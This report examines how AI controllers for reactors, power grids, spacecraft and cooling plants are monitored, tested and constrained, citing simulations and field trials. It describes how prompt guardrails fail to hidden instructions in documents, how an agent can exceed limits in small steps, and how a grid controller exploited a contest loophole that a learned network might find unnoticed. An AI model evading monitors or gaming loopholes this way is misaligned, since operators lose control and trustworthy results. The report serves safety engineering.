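Suppose an AI issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, unsafe commands reach the equipment at a rate of:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is the upper limit for SIL 2. But suppose 1 per cent of the unsafe commands come from a sensor fault that also disables the monitor. The monitor misses all of those, and the rate becomes:

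0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is eleven times higher and just above the limit for SIL 1. Making the monitor 1,000 times better at catching the other unsafe commands would only reduce the rate to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help more, reducing the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ if it cut the share of common-cause failures from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. DART's collision-avoidance function had no separate source of data.

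Shared software can have the same effect. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, so engineers should, where possible, avoid using the same navigation program or physical model in an AI and its monitor.

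The fallback controller can fail too. If it fails in one out of 1,000 interventions, it adds about another 10⁻⁶ per hour to the risk in this example. An independent protection system reduces the remaining risk. Purdue University's PUR-1 research reactor kept its existing protection system when researchers tried AI there.

Engineers also need evidence for the monitor's miss rate. Testing it takes about 3,000 unsafe commands. An AI that produces one per 1,000 hours would need three million hours to produce that many, so engineers have to create most of them artificially. The measured miss rate may not hold after the AI is retrained. If retraining removes the obvious mistakes that the monitor used to catch, the AI will issue fewer unsafe commands, but the monitor will miss a larger share of those that remain.

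### When the system cannot simply stop

Full braking works for the docking craft because standing still relative to the target is safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, but its fallback controller can fly it in a circle clear of other traffic. Similarly, Dunlap and colleagues used elliptical orbits around the docking target as safe places for a spacecraft, because it can stay on one without burning fuel.

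*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes the "safe mode" of today's spacecraft as a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. A craft in safe mode turns to the Sun and waits for instructions, which protects its power supply but will not move it out of another satellite's path.

A satellite on a collision course needs a fallback controller that can manoeuvre, and a monitor that activates it early. Ignoring orbital motion, a change in speed of 1 centimetre per second moves a satellite 864 metres in a day but only 6 metres in ten minutes. Waiting makes the prediction more certain, but the satellite then needs a larger change in speed, and eventually its thrusters cannot move it far enough. If both satellites can manoeuvre, their operators still need to agree on which one moves, even with onboard monitors.

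The research programme also required spacecraft to be passively safe near others, meaning that a craft whose thrusters fail must drift clear of them. Leaving the thrusters off is therefore an acceptable fallback, but the monitor has to enforce the rule from the start of the approach, when the AI's commands may look harmless.

A power grid has to keep running, so its fallback controller needs spare generating capacity. Suppose four 400-megawatt generators are meeting 1,100 megawatts of demand, and the AI proposes shutting one down to save fuel. The remaining three can supply 1,200 megawatts, which is enough unless one of them fails. The other two would then supply only 800 megawatts, and the fallback controller would have to cut off customers using 300 megawatts. The monitor should reject the command unless batteries or imports can reliably fill that gap.

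Disconnecting some customers can be better than letting the whole grid collapse, and grid operators already disconnect them automatically when frequency falls too low. This kind of fallback limits harm but does not prevent all of it, so the safety case has to state how much harm is acceptable.

### When the monitor intervenes too often

A cautious monitor produces false alarms. A monitor that checks commands once a second and wrongly rejects one safe command in 10,000 will raise a false alarm about once every three hours. If the AI issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for each unsafe command. Widening the margin for sensor errors lowers the chance of missing an unsafe command but makes false alarms more frequent.

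Frequent interventions can remove the benefit of using AI. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained networks to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor intervened in 80.6 per cent of steps on a simulated pendulum. The system was safe, but it behaved like a conventional controller and the network contributed almost nothing. In the drone tests, a filter kept a network within its speed limits and saved fuel, but prevented it from inspecting every point.

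Engineers can reduce rapid switching by leaving the fallback controller in charge until the system is well inside the safe set. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues propose responding in stages, starting with small corrections, then a longer period in a parking orbit, and finally safe mode.

People may also respond to false alarms by disabling the monitor. The prototype interface in the Safe Trusted Autonomy programme lets satellite operators set each limit, rank them by priority and turn individual ones off. Operators need some of this freedom because missions differ and limits can conflict. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the limits that are switched on, so a safety case should state who may turn one off and for how long.

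### Harm that builds up gradually

A monitor that checks each command separately can miss harm that accumulates. Suppose a reservoir holds 120 million cubic metres of usable water and gains 1 million a day. The AI that runs its hydroelectric plant is allowed to release up to 5 million a day. Releasing that much every day never breaks the limit, but it empties the reservoir in 30 days. To make the water last through a 60-day dry season, the AI could release only 3 million a day on average.

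*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing filters for vehicles. They mainly check whether the next manoeuvre avoids a collision and keeps the vehicle on the road, but not whether it will have enough of its budget left to complete the mission.

A monitor can limit a quantity that accumulates over time if the state it checks includes that quantity. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn and Hamilton, 2024) describes a filter that limits how long a spacecraft points in directions that make it too hot or too cold, and reduces wear on the equipment that turns it. The Safe Trusted Autonomy programme used a switching monitor to limit total fuel use because the researchers could not express that limit as a control barrier function.

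Fuel is a particular problem because the filter uses some. In the inspection experiment, a craft with enough fuel for a total speed change of 15 metres per second could typically have completed the inspection without the filter but not with it. A monitor that prevents every immediate danger could therefore leave a spacecraft without enough fuel to avoid a later one.

General-purpose agents can exceed a limit in small steps, deliberately or accidentally. An agent allowed to raise an alarm threshold by at most 1 per cent a day can raise it by about 35 per cent in 30 days. An absolute maximum prevents this, but only for quantities that engineers thought to limit.

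### Text guardrails and physical limits

Developers of general-purpose models often rely on safety instructions in the prompt, output filters, or a second model that reviews the output. These guardrails resemble a runtime monitor in a control loop, except that the monitor checks the effect of a command on equipment instead of checking text.

| Check | What it works on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
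| Instructions in the prompt | The model's own behaviour | The model ignores or misinterprets them, or follows hidden instructions in a document |
| Output filter | The wording of a proposed action | The model expresses a dangerous action in an unexpected way |
| Review by a second model | The proposed action and its explanation | Both models make the same mistake or read the same misleading document |
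| Physical limit | The command's numerical value and the measured state of the plant | A sensor is wrong, or nobody set a limit on the quantity that matters |

A program that enforces a pressure limit converts each value to a standard unit before comparing it with the maximum. It therefore treats "12 bar" and "1.2 megapascals" as the same pressure, whereas a text filter that looks for "12 bar" would miss the second. Hidden instructions in a maintenance manual might mislead both the agent and a reviewing model, but they would not affect this comparison as long as the agent cannot edit the limit.

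Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company MSBAI, argue for physical limits on these grounds. In their system, GURU, AI models propose actions, a rules program checks each consequential one against hard limits, and an established physical simulation or algorithm makes the final decision. They conclude that language models can help people express their intentions and review evidence, but should not automate consequential safety decisions.

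The company stands to benefit from this conclusion, and it mainly measured other benefits. Its system raised the share of successful airflow simulations on unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent. The company did not compare text guardrails with physical limits on how many dangerous plant commands each would stop, and its reactor controller is still a proposal. Auto GCAS and the spacecraft experiments provide stronger evidence for physical limits, since their monitors worked with measured or simulated motion rather than descriptions of it.

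Text guardrails remain useful for harms that no physical measurement reveals in time. A pressure limit would not stop an agent from giving an operator false advice, disclosing a plant's security arrangements, or writing a misleading maintenance report, because none of these requires a command to the equipment. A reviewing model might catch some of them, but engineers would have to estimate its miss rate by testing, because they cannot calculate it from physics as they can a stopping distance.

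## What simulation and laboratory experiments show

In a simulator, researchers can trigger a line failure or a sudden change in demand and present the same event to every controller they test. They have used such experiments to compare learned controllers with conventional ones on simulated reactors and power grids. The meaning of the results depends on how faithfully the simulator represents the equipment and on what the researchers chose to measure.

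### Learned controllers for small reactors

In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) simulated Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt reactor design that fits in a shipping container. Eight drums surround its core, each with neutron-absorbing material on one side. Turning that side towards the core lowers the power, and turning it away raises it. The controllers had to turn the drums so that power followed a changing target.

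The conventional baseline was a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the standard type in industry. It sets the speed of the drums from the error e, the gap between target and actual power:

drum speed = K₁ × e + K₂ × (accumulated e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The researchers tuned the three constants on a 200-second practice run and got 0.078, 0 and 0.3. With these values, the controller turns the drums outwards at 0.156 degrees per second when power stays 2 percentage points below target.

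The learned controllers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. They trained on the same practice run, and each second they earned a score of 2 minus the size of the error. One network moved all eight drums together, another could move each drum separately, and in a third arrangement, eight copies of one network each controlled a single drum.

| | PID | One network, drums together | One network, drums separate | Eight copies, one per drum |
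|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 200-second test | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Average error, 200-second test at low power | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Average error, 20,000-second test | 0.0064 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 0.19 |
| Drum movement in the first test, degrees | 92 | 92 | 228 | 95 |

In the short tests, the network that moved the drums together cut the PID controller's error, measured in percentage points of full power, by about 60 per cent. In the test lasting five and a half hours, its error was 40 times larger than PID's. Over hours, a reactor accumulates xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, and the network was trained only on runs too short for xenon to matter. However, PID had the largest momentary error in the long test, so an engineer concerned with peak error might rank the two controllers differently from one concerned with average error. The University of Michigan's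 news article about the study, *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, reports the successes but not the long test.

The network that controlled the drums separately had the lowest error in both short tests, but it did this by turning some drums in opposite directions. In a real core, this would make some regions hotter than others. The simulator could not show this uneven heating because it used point kinetics, which treats the whole core as a single point. In the long test, the same network soon drove several drums to the end of their travel, leaving few to control the reactor.

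The researchers also trained a version with a penalty for uneven movement. In the long test, its total error was 1,058 and its average error was 0.68, so the run must have lasted only about 1,555 of the 20,000 seconds. During tests, the simulator ended a run when power passed 110 per cent of its rated value, so this controller probably broke the experiment's only safety limit. Its average error was still lower than the 2.22 of a controller that finished the test, so a comparison of averages alone would have ranked it higher.

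Tunkle and colleagues use PID as a reference point and expect a controller with a built-in model of the reactor to beat it, though such controllers may be too slow to use a detailed core model. They left accidents to the reactor's separate emergency rods and did not simulate them. The results therefore show how well a network follows demand in normal operation, but not whether it could perform a safety function.

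A second reactor study ran the controller on a separate computer. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) connected neural-network controllers to a digital twin (a detailed simulation of a particular design) of a 10-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The twin ran in real time and exchanged readings and commands with the controller over an industrial network protocol. The neural networks learned to reproduce start-ups by a conventional controller. They were scored on how closely they matched it, so the experiment could show that they were as good as that controller but not better.

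In the start-ups that the report describes in detail, power settled between 9.8 and 10.02 megawatts against a target of 10. A hard limit kept rod speed at or below 0.125 millimetres per second throughout. Training was less reliable. Of 25 training runs, including five for troubleshooting, only six produced usable networks. Those six runs produced 13 usable networks in total, and no network with 16 or 32 neurons per layer succeeded. An operator who retrained such a controller regularly would need to allow for many failed attempts. The researchers also added no sensor noise, so the twin's readings were perfect.

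An earlier phase of the same project had trained networks on recordings of start-ups. They predicted the rod positions in test recordings very accurately, but when one of them controlled the twin, power levelled off at 6.37 megawatts. Others reached 10 megawatts but raised the power too fast. High accuracy on recordings is weak evidence that a network will work as a controller, because a slightly wrong prediction doesn't affect the next reading in a recording. In a control loop, the wrong rod position changes the reactor's state, and the network must then act on readings unlike any in its training data.

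### Power-grid contests

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests that began in 2019, gives grid researchers a shared test. Competitors use Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE, France's transmission grid operator. Every five simulated minutes, a controller may change generator output or switch lines between connection points inside a substation, which reroutes power at almost no cost. A line that stays overloaded is disconnected, and the run ends when the grid collapses.

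On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the best learned controllers rarely fail. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) ran 28-day scenarios and measured the share of that time each controller kept the grid running. Doing nothing achieved 10.5 per cent. DQN, a basic learning method, did worse than that, at 1.1 per cent. The best controller reached 98.4 per cent using a method based on AlphaZero, which comes from board games and searches possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The controller did best with the simplest score, which recorded only whether the grid survived.

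An average of 98.4 per cent could result from the grid collapsing in the last 11 hours of every scenario, or immediately in one scenario out of 64, so the average does not show how often the grid collapsed. A grid operator would need to know the number of blackouts and the size of each.

Results on small grids are also a poor guide to performance on large ones. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built the *RL2Grid* benchmark with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany and tested standard learning methods on month-long scenarios. The best method kept the 14-substation grid running for 99 per cent of the month, but no method exceeded 29 per cent on grids with 36 or 118 substations. The researchers limited training to 48 hours, and longer training or more specialised methods might do better. One method rose from 74 to 99 per cent on the small grid when it was given a simple rule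 from human practice, which was to leave the grid alone while every line was below 95 per cent of its capacity.

Marchesini and colleagues also tried to train controllers to respect safety limits. The usual approach subtracts a penalty from the score:

training objective = reward − λ × (cost of violations − permitted cost)

In every time step, the researchers counted a cost of 1 for each line that was overloaded or had disconnected through overload. The training process adjusts the weight λ of this penalty. Controllers trained with the penalty survived for less time than those trained without it, and their overloads were more severe. The researchers suspect that the penalty made the task too hard to learn. Adding a constraint to the training objective is therefore no evidence that the resulting controller satisfies it.

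A controller that stayed within the permitted total might still be unacceptable. A cost of 10 could come from ten brief overloads on ten different days, or from one line that disconnected and stayed out for 50 minutes. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the benchmark to several controllers that share one grid, where such costs can also arise from one controller's effect on another.

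The 2026 contest added attacks by a simulated opponent, which disconnected a line about every 32 hours in each of three regions of a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) entered a controller with no learned component, described in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. It uses quick approximations to pick promising actions, simulates each for the next ten minutes, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. It kept the grid running through 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test.

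Adding learned components at three points in the controller produced no detectable benefit. One attempt used models trained to predict which actions would help the grid survive later failures. Given one action that helped and one that did not, the models ranked them correctly only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results apply only to the models tested, and learned controllers have won earlier contests. Still, a utility that can get similar performance from explicit calculations has less reason to take on the difficulty of showing that a neural network is safe.

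### Success that depends on the simulator's rules

Part of the 2026 controller's success came from a peculiarity of the contest. The simulated opponent cancelled its attack on a region if any line it might target there was already out of service, so the controller disconnected one such line in each region in advance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclosed this and measured its effect on 764 scenarios of their own.

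| Controller | Weeks completed, out of 764 | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without disconnecting lines in advance | 679 | 2,378 |
| Takes no action | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The controller was effective even without the trick, completing 679 weeks despite 2,378 attacks. On a real grid, deliberately keeping three lines out of service would remove spare capacity, and an attacker could choose another line. Restoring lost lines is normally good practice, but in the simulation it exposed the region to attack again, and the controller that did only this (last row) performed worse than one that did nothing.

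The researchers knew about the loophole because they had written the rule themselves. A neural network could have learned the same loophole through trial and error, and no one would have known unless they noticed that attacks had become unusually rare.

Because the researchers also ran both versions on the same scenarios, they could compare them week by week. Disconnecting lines in advance prevented a collapse in 60 weeks but caused one in 33 weeks that the controller would otherwise have completed. The net gain of 27 weeks does not show these 33 new collapses. A safety engineer would want to examine each of them, particularly since the controller opened these lines without first simulating the result.

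Contest scores can also obscure collapses. Operating costs, including the cost of a blackout, counted for 80 per cent of the overall score, and the use of renewable energy counted for 20 per cent. In an earlier phase with different scenarios, the controller completed 184 of 208 weeks and scored 72.9. In the final phase it completed five more weeks but scored only 64.4, and the researchers have not found out why.

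The same controller can behave differently on two copies of a simulator. In the researchers' runs, the controller updated its estimates of how power would flow whenever the layout of the grid changed. On the contest's computers, it kept using the estimates for the original layout, because it read them from a part of the software that the contest platform never updated. A mismatch like this could easily remain when a controller moves from a test laboratory to a control room.

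Marchesini and colleagues list further differences between Grid2Op and real operation. Real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points, and the simulator's demand and generation data are synthetic. Operators must ensure that the grid can withstand the loss of any single component, whereas the simulator disconnects a few lines at random. Researchers can correct the differences they know about, but a good result in simulation doesn't show that a system can handle an event nobody thought to simulate, such as a fault in the program that reports the state of the lines.

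### False readings and flipped bits

Simulators also let researchers corrupt a controller's inputs. Tunkle and colleagues added random errors to the reactor's power readings, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and repeated each test 50 times. As the noise increased, the learned controllers followed the target more closely than PID and moved the drums less. The researchers think this was partly because the learned controllers also received the drum positions, which PID did not use. Some of the advantage may come from this extra measurement rather than from learning.

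Random errors are easier to handle than consistent ones. If independent readings are typically wrong by 2 points, the average of 100 readings is typically wrong by only 0.2. But averaging does not help if a sensor always reads 5 points too low, and any controller that holds that sensor's reading at 100 per cent will run the reactor at 105. Tunkle and colleagues left consistent errors to later research. An attacker who falsifies measurements can choose whichever error does the most damage at that moment.

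*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a grid controller withstands interference. The researchers added programs called perturbation agents to the 14-substation simulation and expressed the controller's performance as a percentage of its undisturbed performance. They also made a colour-coded map of which values in the grid were most vulnerable. A utility could use such a map to decide which sensors to duplicate first. In *Robust defense against extreme grid events using dual-policy reinforcement learning agents* (2025), an opponent repeatedly attacks the grid while a learned controller tries to keep it running. These attacks help to identify dangerous combinations of failures.

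The strength of evidence that a controller is robust depends on the attacker it was tested against. A controller that withstands random interference may fail against an attacker who has studied it, so researchers reporting robustness should state what the attacker could see and change.

Engineers can also test a spacecraft's neural network by corrupting the network itself. An ESA presentation on Europe's machine-learning handbook for space engineering lists tests for radiation-induced bit flips, along with tests that use noise or inputs unlike the training data. In the simplest version of a bit-flip test, engineers flip one bit in a stored parameter, run the control loop, and record whether the spacecraft stays within its limits.

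The size of a neural network determines how thoroughly engineers can test the effects of bit flips in its parameters. A controller with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 416,000 possible single-bit flips, and a computer can try them all. An image network with 138 million parameters has 4.4 billion, so engineers have to sample. If 3,000 flips chosen at random cause no dangerous failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would do so in the situations they tested. Each situation needs its own sample, because a flip that is harmless in steady flight may be dangerous during docking.

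Editing parameters in software misses some effects of radiation, because a particle can also strike the processor while it is calculating, or the memory that holds the program. Placing the actual chip in a particle beam tests these parts too, along with any error correction. But the beam hits at random, so engineers may not know which bit caused a failure, whereas a software test records it exactly.

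### Operators working with AI

In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the contest organisers envisage AI assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system, and they made trust the theme of their next contest. AI4REALNET (2026), the project behind the latest contest, is developing an interface with an alarm function through which operators and AI agents work together.

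Judging by the simulator's timing, an operator would have several minutes to review such an assistant's response to an ordinary overload, but no time to review its response to a severe one. In the 2026 contest, a line disconnects after more than three consecutive five-minute steps of overload, but immediately if it carries more than twice its limit. The controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. Researchers could test the effect of human approval by delaying the controller's commands by, say, five minutes and counting the additional collapses.

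That would measure the harm caused by waiting, but not whether the operator makes a good decision. To test that, experimenters can put operators at a simulated control desk, have the AI make a recommendation the experimenters know is wrong, and record whether the operator rejects it and how quickly. A comparison group should face the same emergency without AI, because operators make mistakes unaided too. To study takeover, experimenters can switch the AI off during a disturbance and time how long the operator needs to understand the state of the grid and stabilise it.

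The number of participants limits what such an experiment can establish. If 20 operators each receive one wrong recommendation and all reject it, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of accepting one is still about 14 per cent. Participants also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to go wrong. An operator who has seen the AI give good advice every day for two years may be much less alert, and an afternoon session in a laboratory cannot reproduce that.

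In the sodium-cooled reactor project, student researchers at Purdue University started up the digital twin over an encrypted connection to New Mexico. The demonstration tested the remote-control system, not the students' judgement. When the connection drops, the system logs the interruption, but the operator's screen continues to plot the last known values. The display then resembles the flat-lined charts that FirstEnergy's staff overlooked in 2003. It would be worth testing this design on operators by freezing the readings without warning and measuring how long they take to notice.

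### Language-model agents in grid simulators

In 2026, several research groups tested language-model agents on engineering studies of power grids. These agents run simulations and write reports, so they advise people and do not operate equipment.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find pairs of simultaneous failures that would overload the remaining lines. A grid with 186 lines has 17,205 possible pairs, and the benchmark limits how many checks the agent may run, so the agent has to choose which pairs to check. A separate program, hidden from the agent, then recalculates the physics and scores the report, so the agent cannot pass by writing a convincing account of a harmless failure.

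The first version uses variations of a standard grid with 39 connection points. It compares three locally run language models and one from OpenAI with conventional scripts. The scripts are an important baseline because one that tries the most heavily loaded lines first may already do well. Power flow is calculated with a simplified method that ignores voltage, so an agent could do well without being able to recognise a failure that makes the voltage collapse.

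Other systems restrict what the agent can do. In *Grid-Orch* (2026), a language model can reach the simulator only through 36 defined tools and cannot run its own code. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that reads requests to connect new equipment to the grid, runs simulations, and approves or rejects each request based on any violations in the results.

Both designs prevent an agent from inventing the result of a simulation, but the agent can still simulate the wrong case. Suppose a developer wants to connect a 50-megawatt solar farm at connection point 39, and the agent enters 93. The simulator correctly reports no violations at point 93, and the agent approves the project. A useful test would therefore check the final answer and compare the values the agent entered with those in the request.

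Researchers have also begun tests closer to real-time control. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) combines a language model with reinforcement learning and tests it on grids from the L2RPN contests, including one with more than 70,000 possible switching actions. The limits on an agent's tools matter more here, because a wrong number would change the state of the grid rather than produce a faulty report.

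### ESA's project on verifying machine learning

Researchers design most of these experiments for individual papers, so the results are hard to compare. In April 2025, ESA began a project with the Polish company KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space to establish a common procedure for verifying and validating machine learning in space. The partners are writing a plan and recommendations, building test software, and applying the process to three use cases. They hope to extend ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which supports European space standards but does not set requirements.

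The three uses give AI different amounts of influence over a spacecraft. In the first, a model looks for anomalies in telemetry, the measurements a satellite sends to the ground. If the model only raises alarms, a person can check them. In the second, vision-based navigation, a model estimates the craft's position from camera images, and an error can feed directly into a manoeuvre. In the third, Earth observation, a mistake usually spoils data rather than endangering the satellite.

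Work on telemetry was the first to reach conferences, with two presentations in April and May 2026. One combined formal verification with conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting a margin of error around a model's output. Engineers run the model on examples it has not seen, called a calibration set, and sort its errors by size. For n examples and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the error in position:

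k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 90, so the engineers use the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 volts, they add and subtract 0.4 volts from each new prediction to get a range. The true value will fall within that range at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever model they use. A reading outside the range can trigger an alarm.

The guarantee holds only if new readings resemble the calibration set, so it can fail under distribution shift. It is also an average over all readings. If a satellite spends 5 per cent of its time manoeuvring, a margin with 95 per cent coverage could be wrong in every manoeuvre. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating each phase of the mission separately, provided they have enough examples of each. The accepted miss rate sets the number of false alarms.

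Vision-based navigation is harder to test because the simulator has to produce realistic images. *Validation Methodologies for AI-Based Vision Systems for Autonomous Navigation in Space* (Wassner, 2026) describes a persistent gap between simulation and real operation. Engineers can start with synthetic images, which are easy to produce in large numbers and come with the exact position of every object. They can then point a real camera at a display or a physical model, which introduces lens distortion and sensor noise. Robotic facilities such as ESA's GRALS also reproduce the motion of an approach. Each step makes the test more realistic but slower, so engineers can try fewer combinations of lighting, distance and rotation.

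## Trials on working reactors, plants and spacecraft

A trial on real equipment can expose faults that nobody put into the simulator. Engineers also have to protect the equipment during the trial, so they restrict what the AI may do and for how long. A good result is therefore evidence only for the AI operating under those restrictions.

### Data-centre cooling

The longest of these trials took place in Google's data centres, where pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove heat from the computers. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. In August 2018, DeepMind and Google announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a newer version was applying its settings directly.

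Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the one with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints. It discarded options whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The local control system then checked the chosen settings against the operators' own limits before applying them. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over.

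Google and DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months. They did not publish how often the local control system rejected a setting or an operator took over, which would have been better evidence about safety. The trial does show that a learned component can set targets for an industrial plant for months when conventional controls check each target.

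DeepMind researchers later tried a similar approach at two other facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 per cent.

### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas of charged particles, away from its walls. The plasma can escape within milliseconds, so a person cannot approve each command. In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne described a neural network that set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

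The network had learned by trial and error in a simulator. On the real machine, a conventional controller started each discharge and then handed over to the network, which held the plasma in several shapes and once held two separate plasmas in the chamber at the same time. The network controlled the equipment directly, but each discharge lasted only a few seconds. Losing control of the plasma in a small research tokamak usually means losing one experiment, but in a large one it could damage the machine. The result supports the claim that a network trained in simulation can control a fast, unstable process, but it is little evidence of how such a network would perform over months in a power station.

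Seo, Kim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had used a learned controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to adjust heating and plasma shape before a predicted instability could develop. In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a larger tokamak called SPARC.

### Remote control of the PUR-1 reactor

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced that software in Idaho had automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor in a pool of water at Purdue University in Indiana (*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). Patel (2026) describes this as a first for the United States in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. POWER Magazine gives PUR-1's thermal power as 12 kilowatts, about 1/1,800 that of the microreactor Tunkle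 and colleagues simulated.

The software did not operate the reactor's three control rods. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reactor's control system sends out data through a one-way link, so the digital twin cannot send commands back to it. Commands go instead to a separate test rig in the pool, which moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foil. Moving this rod causes a small change in the reactor's power, which the reactor's own instruments detect.

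The trial linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and cloud servers in Virginia in one control loop. The loop calculated how to move the auxiliary rod, reduced small fluctuations in power and kept the reactor steady without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand.

The reinforcement-learning model's role is less clear. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the team first adjusted the power with an automatic control loop, then made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement-learning model running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The laboratory does not say whether the model moved the real rod or only a simulated one. *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the model itself as simulating the physics, which would be a different role. Theos and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the methods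 available for controlling the rod, but the control results they present come from a PID controller and model-predictive control, which uses a model of the reactor to choose each movement.

The trial therefore demonstrates remote automatic control of a real reactor's power. It is not yet firm evidence that a learned component controlled one.

PUR-1's own safety system remained in control throughout. According to Curtiss-Wright, which worked on the reactor's digital controls, the reactor shuts down automatically when certain measurements pass their limits. Errors are also less dangerous at PUR-1 than at most reactors. In its licence application, Purdue University treated the mishandling of a fuel plate as the worst accident it had to analyse. The reactor has no engineered safety features, the term for equipment such as emergency cooling.

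Even an independent safety system depends on its instruments. Campus Alert Archive's *Three Times the Licensed Power for Nearly a Year* reports that PUR-1 ran at about three times its licensed power between October 2019 and September 2020, because of calibration errors made when its instruments were replaced. The excess power was too low to damage the fuel. But a shutdown limit based on the same faulty readings would also have allowed too much power, whether a person or an AI was moving the control rods.

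Work on the digital twin shows how errors can accumulate between a simulation and a reactor. A neural network trained to reproduce simulated neutron levels differed from the simulation by an average of 3.6 per cent, but its predictions differed by 17.8 per cent from gold-foil measurements in the reactor. The twin's estimates of total power, which came from other models, were off by an average of 9.2 per cent over two start-up and shutdown cycles.

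The twin also has to keep up with the reactor's control system, which updates once a second. Sending encrypted data to the twin took about 0.39 seconds in separate tests, leaving about 0.61 seconds for everything else. The models ran fast enough, but drawing the three-dimensional neutron display sometimes took too long, so Theos and colleagues suggest updating the display less often. They also had to move the sensor that measured the auxiliary rod's position because it was picking up reflections from nearby objects.

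Idaho National Laboratory has not published how long the July trial ran, how closely power followed its target, or what happened when something went wrong. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) lists tests that would help answer the last question. These tests, proposed for a related controller on PUR-1, include a drifting sensor, falsified readings, a lost connection and an unexpected change in reactivity, the quantity that determines whether power rises or falls. By March 2026, the team had completed remote rod movements and two-way communication.

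Chatzidakis (2026) presents a separate design for PUR-1 that would limit a learned component's choices more tightly. Written rules first restrict the available actions. A neural network then predicts the result of each one, and a scoring program rejects any predicted to break a safety limit and chooses the best of the rest. Because the safety check depends on the network's predictions, it is less independent than a monitor that uses its own physical model.

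### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent operate Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, about 100 million kilometres from Earth. Ground staff gave the program goals, and it worked out a schedule, commanded the equipment and used a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults. It had no learned component. Ground staff could switch it off and return control to the conventional flight software.

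On the second day, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of the program that ran at the same time had become stuck waiting for each other. This kind of fault can begin in three steps:

1. One part checks whether an event has happened and finds that it has not.
2. Before that part starts waiting, the other part reports the event.
3. The first part starts waiting for a report that it has already missed.

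The fault appears only if the report arrives in the short gap between the check and the wait. If this happened in one run out of 10,000, testers would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it in a thousand runs. Programmers can remove the gap by locking the two steps together.

Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error in another part of the program. They had built a simplified model of that part and used a tool called SPIN to examine the orders in which its steps could occur. SPIN found five errors, but the model did not include the part that failed in flight. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues described the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (2000).

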